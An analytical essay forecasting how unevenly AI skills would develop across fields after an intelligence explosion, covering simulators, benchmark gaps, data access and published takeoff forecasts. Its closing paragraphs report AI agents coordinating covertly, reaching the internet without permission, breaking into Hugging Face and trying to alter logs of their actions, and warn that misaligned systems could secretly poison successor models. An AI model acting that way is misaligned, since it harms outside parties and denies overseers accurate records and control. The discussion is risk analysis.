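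Suppose a worn seal on the filler makes bottles drip, but only in humid weather. If nobody tells the AI this, the bottles in its simulation won't drip, and it could practise for a million simulated shifts without meeting the problem. Small errors also build up over a long task. If a simulator gets each step right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it has about a 61% chance of getting all of fifty steps right. At 95% a step, the chance is about 8%.

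Training on data from outside a field can fill some of the gaps. Waymo (2026) built its latest driving simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes and was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained the simulator further to also produce readings for lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. The simulator can now generate a tornado or an elephant in the road, although Waymo's cars may never have encountered either. Simulators trained only on a company's own driving data have much more trouble with such events.

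This is an important exception to the catch-22, because the missing knowledge came from other people's videos. The same approach might teach a simulator how bottles fall and get stuck. It would help less with a worn seal or the pressure inside a pipe, which video rarely shows. Scenes that look realistic can also be wrong about motion, as when a simulated elephant looks right but moves unlike a real one. Waymo has published realistic-looking scenes without reporting how much practising in them improves real driving.

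Practice in a simulation also needs a score, and automatic scores can be too generous even in programming. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three software projects reviewed 296 code changes written by five AI models and 47 written by people, without being told which came from AI. The projects had accepted all 47 human changes years earlier, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them in the study. METR therefore measured the models against that 68%, so an acceptance rate of 34% counted as 50%.

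Even with this correction, the acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the benchmark's tests. Roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the projects. Some changes broke other code or didn't properly fix the problem, so poor style was not the only reason.

The models had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, as human programmers usually can. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, and it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also about a year old. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that tests can also err the other way, because a test written to check one particular solution may reject other correct ones. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it examined.

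The study supports Reed's claim that an AI could keep improving its scores in a data centre without improving as much at the real work. It doesn't show that the gap is permanent, because a company could also train the AI on maintainers' reviews. If a training run needed 100,000 reviews and each took 20 minutes, people would have to spend about 33,000 hours reviewing. Two hundred maintainers could finish in a month, but most software projects have far fewer people who know the code that well.

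### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a well-known example of AI that had to learn partly by doing dangerous work. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare them with AlphaZero. Both improved in a loop. As the cars drove better, they could go to more realistic places and collect better data, which improved their driving further. This process took over two decades for cars but a few hours for AlphaZero. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to safety, which limited how much a company could expand from one round to the next.

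The comparison is somewhat unfair because AlphaZero's few hours cover a single training run with a finished method, whereas the two decades include inventing the methods and improving the sensors. An AI that already had an excellent way of learning would not need all of that time.

The limit on expansion would remain. If human drivers have a certain kind of fatal crash once every 100 million miles on average, cars exactly as dangerous would have a 37% chance of driving that far without one, and a 5% chance of driving 300 million miles without one. So 100 million miles without such a crash is only weak evidence that a company's cars are safer than human drivers. The company could drive 300 million miles within weeks if it put enough cars on the road, but nobody would let it use that many before it had shown that they were safe.

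So the company has to start small. If each car drives 100,000 miles a year, and the company starts with 10 cars and multiplies the fleet by ten every year, the fleet will have driven only 111 million miles after three years. It will pass 300 million about ten weeks into the fourth. Nearly all of the delay comes at the beginning, when the company has the least evidence of safety, and data become plentiful once the cars are good enough to deploy widely.

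Simulation has shortened this process but not replaced it. By February 2026, Waymo's system had driven billions of miles in simulation. It had also driven more than 220 million miles on real roads, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury, according to Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*. Careful practice eventually produced a safe driver, at least in the areas where Waymo operates.

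Most jobs are less dangerous than driving, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that mistakes in booking travel or serving customers are still serious enough to make learning on the job difficult. A bottling plant could let the AI run one line with an operator beside the stop button, where a mistake would probably just spill some drink. Contamination would be far worse, so the plant would probably keep people in charge of cleaning and testing for much longer.

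### Getting permission to learn

All these calculations assume that companies and workers cooperate. Davidson regards this as a bigger uncertainty than how long recording would take. Many firms make their money from knowledge that competitors lack, and an AI trained on that knowledge could end up working for those competitors. AI suppliers currently win business customers by promising never to train on the customers' data.

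Davidson gives two reasons to expect firms to change their minds. An AI company could use the knowledge across the whole economy, so it could afford to pay a firm more than the firm's expected future profits, perhaps in the AI company's shares. Or the firm could agree to an exclusive deal, in which the AI learns from the firm's data and works only for that firm. The firm would then keep its advantage, with an AI holding the expertise instead of employees.

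An exclusive deal gives up the benefit of recording many people at once. A bottler with 50 operators could record enough in 25 working days for an AI with human sample efficiency, but would need a century for an AI that required a thousand times as much experience. Davidson accepts that learning would be slower without pooling data across firms. The AI company could reduce the problem by buying recordings outright from a few willing firms, teaching the AI the general trade from those, and using exclusive deals only for what is specific to each plant.

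Firms can refuse to share their data for longer when fewer of them have similar data. If one bottler refuses, the AI company can go to another, and the first may then face a competitor with cheaper production. Davidson's one-year forecast for competitive industries relies on this pressure. TSMC is in a much stronger position because hardly any other company has its knowledge. Reed thinks holders of such data have far more power than they realise, and he says Ukraine already uses the power its war data gives it.

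Reed suggests that an AI company such as Anthropic could also build its own factories and hire people to wear cameras and motion sensors in them. It would then need permission only from its workers, but it would have to build the factories first. Reed expects companies that take this approach to enter industries one at a time.

Workers may also refuse. Davidson says they may strongly resist being replaced, but he doesn't estimate how much delay this could cause. For a common job, the company needs only 1,000 volunteers worldwide, so a few strikes would hardly matter. Shadowing is much easier to stop, because a single operator can refuse to wear the camera, or can wear it and use their best techniques only when it is off. The most skilled people may also have the most to lose by taking part.

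Legal limits on collecting data vary by field. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that rules on health data can prevent hospitals from sharing records with outside companies, and that much of what an organisation knows has never been written down. The AI may therefore have to learn separately inside each organisation. Davidson doubts that the law would cause long delays. This view seems more plausible for a bottling line than for a hospital ward, where every recording would include patients.

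Companies that build practice environments instead of recording people would still face a shortage of experts. McIntyre told Transformer that a company trying to go too fast will "just produce slop". During an intelligence explosion, AI systems could write the software, but experts would still have to explain the job and judge whether the simulation was realistic. If a job needed 5,000 environments and each took 20 hours of an expert's time, the total would be 100,000 hours. Ten thousand bottlers could do that work in ten hours each, but a speciality with only 100 practitioners would need half a year's work from each.

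## Making a forecast field by field

A year after an intelligence explosion, an AI could be expert at accountancy but poor at negotiation, because accountancy firms might sell their files while investors keep their negotiations private. A forecaster therefore needs a separate answer for each field, but can ask the same five questions each time.

### Five questions about a field

The forecaster should first divide the field into kinds of work that would get different forecasts. In biology, for example, analysing a table of gene measurements is a lot like analysing the results of a machine-learning experiment, but moving cells between dishes without contaminating them is a completely different kind of work.

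1. Do records show how people do the work, as well as what they produce?
2. Can a program check the results?
3. How long does one trial take, from the first action to a usable result?
4. Who holds the records, and who could let the AI practise?
5. How closely does the work resemble what the system has already trained on?

The first and last questions matter most for how expert the system is on its first day, and the other three matter most for how far it can improve in the following year.

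Long trials limit how often the system can learn from its own results. If each experiment takes three weeks, a laboratory can run a thousand at once but can complete only about 17 rounds a year, using the results of each to plan the next. Clearing jams on a bottling line allows thousands of rounds in that time, while raising Series B financing may allow none.

### Six fields

The table assumes that a software-driven intelligence explosion has happened. The levels in the last three columns are judgements and don't come from any experiment or published forecast.

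| Field | Records, and who holds them | Checking, and length of a trial | Resemblance to earlier training | End of the explosion | A year later, with human-level sample efficiency | A year later, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research | Much public code; the AI company holds the rest | Often automatic; minutes to months | Same field | Above expert | Far above expert | Above expert |
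| Mathematics | Published proofs, open to all | Automatic for formal proofs; minutes to days | Very close | Above expert at proofs | Far above expert at proofs | Above expert at proofs |
| Accountancy | Many finished accounts; firms hold the working papers | Partly automatic; hours to a month | Fairly close | Expert at routine tasks, below expert at judgement | Expert | Expert at common tasks only |
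| Laboratory biology | Many papers, few records of failures or technique; laboratories hold them | By experiment; days to months | Close for analysis, distant for bench work | Near expert at analysis, novice at the bench | Expert at planning and analysis; bench work depends on robots | Expert at analysis, novice at the bench |
| Manual work, such as clearing a jammed filler | Few; employers and workers control access | Easy on site; minutes | Distant | Novice | Expert at common jobs that existing robots can physically do | Novice, except in a few heavily recorded jobs |
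| High-stakes negotiation, such as a Series B | Few and private; founders, investors and lawyers hold them | No automatic check; months to years | Distant | Novice | About as good as an ordinary experienced negotiator | Below expert |

The first row follows largely from the assumption, since an explosion requires systems that are very good at AI research. The main doubt is about research taste, of which there are few records. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste, though only on tasks whose answers the testers could verify.

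Manual work depends on machines as well as skill. An AI might learn from recordings how to free a stuck bottle and still have no robot hand that could do it. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* notes that humanoid robots could eventually generate the training data needed to improve them, but only after companies have put many capable ones to work. AI would therefore probably improve slowly at manual work at first, even with an excellent learning method.

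The accountancy entry in the last column is one of the two least certain. Even if the AI needed a thousand times as much experience as a trainee, a company could record enough accountants to supply it within months. Automated engineers could also build practice tasks from published accounts, and a program can check whether the books balance. But much of an accountant's skill lies in judgements such as whether a customer will ever pay an overdue bill, which nobody can mark until the customer pays or goes bankrupt. The papers that show how accountants make these judgements are confidential. The entry could rise to "expert" if firms released them, but the AI might remain unable to do even some common tasks if firms released nothing.

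The other case is negotiation after a year with human-level sample efficiency. Suppose an investor works closely on 100 deals over a career. An AI that learned as efficiently might need only a few hundred complete deal files, with the emails, drafts and eventual results, and a large law firm might have that many. However, the investor also learned to bargain in thousands of smaller disputes since childhood, and the files would leave out most of the phone calls. On the other hand, slow feedback may keep ordinary negotiators from becoming very good, so the AI may not need to be very good to match them.

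To turn the last two columns into one forecast, the forecaster has to weight them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the explosion produces human-level sample efficiency, and the chance of expert accountancy after a year is 85% with it and 35% without it. The overall chance is

0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.60

There is little evidence for the first number. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. It also estimates that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a 10,000-fold gain equals four years of progress at that pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025) reports that Davidson gave a 50% chance of three years of normal progress happening in one year once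 AI research is fully automated. An explosion could therefore be very fast and still end before training became as efficient as human learning. These estimates concern computing power, though, and the need for data might fall faster or slower.

### From AI research to all cognitive work

*Takeoff Forecast* is a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, and its last step is the one that the table questions. Kokotajlo and Lifland define four milestones:

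- A superhuman coder does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best engineer, but 30 times faster and in many copies.
- A superhuman AI researcher does the same for the whole of AI research.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is further ahead of the best human researcher at the company, by twice the gap between the best and the median.
- An artificial superintelligence is ahead by a similar margin at every cognitive task, compared with the best professionals anywhere.

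For each step between milestones, they estimated how long human researchers would take without AI help or more computing power for training. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work at the start and end of the step, and simulated how long the step would take.

| Step | Human researchers alone | AI speed-up, start to end | Simulated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 to 25 times | 0.3 years |
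| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 0.16 years |

At a constant speed-up of 250 times, 95 years of research would take about 0.38 years. Because the speed-up rises to 2,000 times during the research, the median time falls to 0.16 years, or about two months.

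Only part of that last step is about breadth. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the step in jumps, where one jump is the distance from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher. They estimate that getting far enough ahead of the best people in a whole profession takes a little less than one jump, and that extending this from AI research to every cognitive task takes about half a jump more. They keep this second part small because they expect many of the skills of an extremely good AI researcher to transfer, especially if it had trained in environments designed to teach general skills. They round the total up to 1.5 jumps.

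By their formula, this allows little time for breadth. In their central case, humanity has done 15 years' worth of research, at the 2025 rate, by the time it has a superhuman AI researcher. Each jump multiplies the total by 2.25, so the first brings it to about 34 years. Another 1.5 jumps bring it to about 114, adding 80 years of research. (The published median is 95 years because the simulation draws its inputs from wide ranges.) With one jump instead of 1.5, the step would need only 42 years, so breadth accounts for about 38 of the 80. At a speed-up of at least 250 times, those 38 years take at most eight weeks.

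If breadth took three jumps instead of half a jump, the last step would need about 830 years of research. With the same speed-ups, that research would take roughly 17 months, compared with seven weeks in the central case. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for errors on this scale, since their 80% interval for the last step runs from about four days to more than a century.

A larger problem is that the forecast divides the whole gap by the speed-up. This makes sense if an AI researcher becomes a good negotiator through further AI research. But if it needs a year of access to real negotiations, the step takes at least a year, whether the speed-up is 250 times or 2,000. The forecast's very short last step therefore depends on the assumption that the missing skills will transfer or come from research inside the company. The transfer experiments so far give limited support for that assumption.

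Kokotajlo and Lifland say that synthetic data will probably ease a related bottleneck, collecting data from people. They also answer Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who argue that AI research needs such broad abilities that AI might automate it after most other work. If Erdil and Barnett are right, a system that could do all of AI research would already be good at accountancy, and the table's "end of the explosion" column is too pessimistic. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that AI research needs broad abilities, but expect companies to automate it early because they have strong incentives and easy access to the data.

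The numbers rest on surveys and a good deal of guesswork. Eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind estimated how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the best person there, and their median answer was 6.25 times. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the method's biggest weakness is its estimates of how long people would take without AI. He says Kokotajlo had ideas about some of these estimates, and Lifland roughly extrapolated from them to later milestones.

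AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced this method with a simulation that also includes a growing supply of chips. Between superintelligent AI research and superintelligence, it adds a milestone for an AI that matches or beats the top human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work. To qualify, the AI must be able to fully automate 95% of remote US jobs after three months of preparation with a large technology company's resources.

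This definition allows the AI to learn on the job, so it is closer to the table's later columns than to its first-day column. It leaves out manual work. It also requires either broad skill at the start or fast learning, because an AI that needed five years of recordings for many ordinary jobs could not prepare in three months.

The model nevertheless has no separate measure of sample efficiency. It estimates general skill from skill at AI research, a conversion AI Futures Project calls "very rough", so a forecaster learns very little from it about whether an AI will be good at negotiation. The model also assumes that data progress keeps pace with algorithmic progress. Lifland guesses that including data properly would lengthen his forecasts a bit, at least where synthetic data are hard to rely on.

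Its forecasts of speed are much less extreme than the earlier ones. With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance within three years. He raises these to 30% and 60% after considering factors the model omits, such as faster chip production. The speed depends most on how quickly AI improves at research taste. AI Futures Project reports that replacing Kokotajlo's estimate of that rate with Lifland's lengthens the same step from 1 year to 1.75 years.

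In the 2025 post, Kokotajlo names data efficiency and continual learning (learning throughout use) as the two most plausible limits of present methods. He doubts that either must be solved before AI research can speed up dramatically, since a company could learn from all its deployed agents at once and build new RL environments quickly. He expects the faster research to solve both soon afterwards. This is close to Davidson's position, so the step to broad skill again depends on finding a better way to learn.

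A recent correction shows that such models can miss delays. Until 2026, the simulation left out the time needed to train a model that used new algorithms. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, including that time makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The last step in *Takeoff Forecast* takes two months, which is shorter than some current training runs. The model still leaves out the time it would take to get permission to record a law firm's negotiations.

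Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, starts with broader systems. The abstract in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* (2024) compares the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to progress from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. It projects another jump of that size by 2027, driven by more computing power, better algorithms and turning chatbots into agents. Hundreds of millions of human-level systems could then automate AI research. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized*, Aschenbrenner bases this on the idea of a "drop-in remote worker" and thinks automating AI research is enough to start an intelligence explosion, even if other work is harder to automate.

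On this account, there is hardly any gap to close in office work, because the systems are already general when the intelligence explosion begins. The argument depends heavily on treating ability as one quantity that rises with computing power, as the comparison with school years does. But a model can be better than any high-school student at answering legal questions and still be worse at checking a column of figures, so it has no single school age. If the systems that automate AI research are uneven, we can't estimate how long their weak fields will take to catch up by extrapolating from preschooler to student.

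### Observations that would change the forecast

The most useful evidence would be how many examples an AI needs to learn a new skill, compared with a person. If today's methods need a thousand times as much experience as a person does and next year's need a hundred times as much, a forecaster should give more weight to the column with human-level sample efficiency. The count should include everything people supply for the new skill, such as demonstrations, reviews and hours spent building practice tasks, but not the model's general training.

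Scores in fields that a company left out of training would show how much skill transfers. If an AI trained mainly on research approached expert level in those fields, the table's first-day levels for negotiation and bench work would be too low. If it scored no better there than the previous model, despite large gains in programming and mathematics, those levels would look about right.

Total spending on expert data is harder to interpret. Suppose a company spends $2 billion one year to add 100 skills and $3 billion the next to add 1,000. Its spending has risen by half, but the cost per skill has fallen from $20 million to $3 million. That would be good evidence that skills were becoming easier to add, provided the new skills were as different from one another as the old ones and the model performed them equally well. A fall in total spending would also be ambiguous, because the company might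 have found a better learning method or given up on the difficult fields.

The gap between coding and other work is easier for outsiders to follow. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* tracks coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's central estimate is 2, and he thinks the amount above 1 doubles every five months, so uplift would be 3 after five months and 5 after ten. Suppose uplift for accountants is 1.2. If the 0.2 also doubles every five months, accountants are about a year behind programmers and will reach 2 in that time. If their uplift rises only to 1.3 over the next year, the gap is widening quickly, and fast progress in AI research is doing little for accountancy.

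Comparisons of AI uplift between fields need to use the same method in both. For coding alone, an Anthropic staff survey gave an uplift of 4, whereas a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thinks its result is too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. A forecaster who compared a staff survey of programmers with a controlled study of accountants could find a wide gap even if AI helped both groups equally.

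### Errors in reading an uneven profile

A high benchmark score doesn't show that an AI can do a whole job, because the benchmark may leave out part of the work. Suppose a bookkeeper's monthly work has ten parts, and a benchmark covers nine of them. An AI scores 95% on the benchmark by getting each of those nine parts right 95% of the time, but it gets the tenth, phoning suppliers about missing invoices, right only 20% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the AI completes the whole job correctly about 13% of the time. It could be very useful to a bookkeeper who made the phone calls, but it could not replace the bookkeeper.

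Averaging over fields hides the same kind of weakness. An AI that scores 98% in three fields and 2% in three others averages 50%, as does an AI that scores 50% in all six. The first might work alone in three fields, while the second might not be reliable enough to work alone in any. The average also depends on which fields people choose to measure. If mathematics is one of the first AI's strong fields, adding three more mathematics tests would make it look much more general.

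A third error is to assume that an AI with serious weaknesses is safe. Causing harm may take only one or two skills, while doing a job usually takes all the skills the job involves. An AI that could not run the bottling line might still break into the plant's computers and stop it. Still, Chan and colleagues rightly point out that society would have more time to respond if AI systems became superhuman in cybersecurity and mathematics long before they were superhuman in general.

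Hacking may well be among the first dangerous skills, because it draws on the same training as programming. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* predicts that it will frighten people before bioterrorism does, partly because AI is already improving quickly at coding. In 2026, the best systems tested on freelance projects still failed most of them, yet AI agents hacked a company that year. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to complete security tests separately, coordinated through a makeshift message board. They got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

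The order in which an AI gains skills also affects whether defences can keep up with attacks. In cybersecurity, AI can help find and repair weaknesses about as fast as it helps exploit them. Chan and colleagues contrast this with biology, where AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture, distribute and administer vaccines. An AI that was expert at biological design but a novice at manufacturing could therefore help an attacker more than a health service.

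AI research is itself a dangerous skill for an uneven system to have. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, could "poison" the development of their successors. A system would need to be very good at AI research to do this without its developers noticing. Any system that drives an intelligence explosion will be that good at AI research, even if it is bad at other things, such as negotiation.
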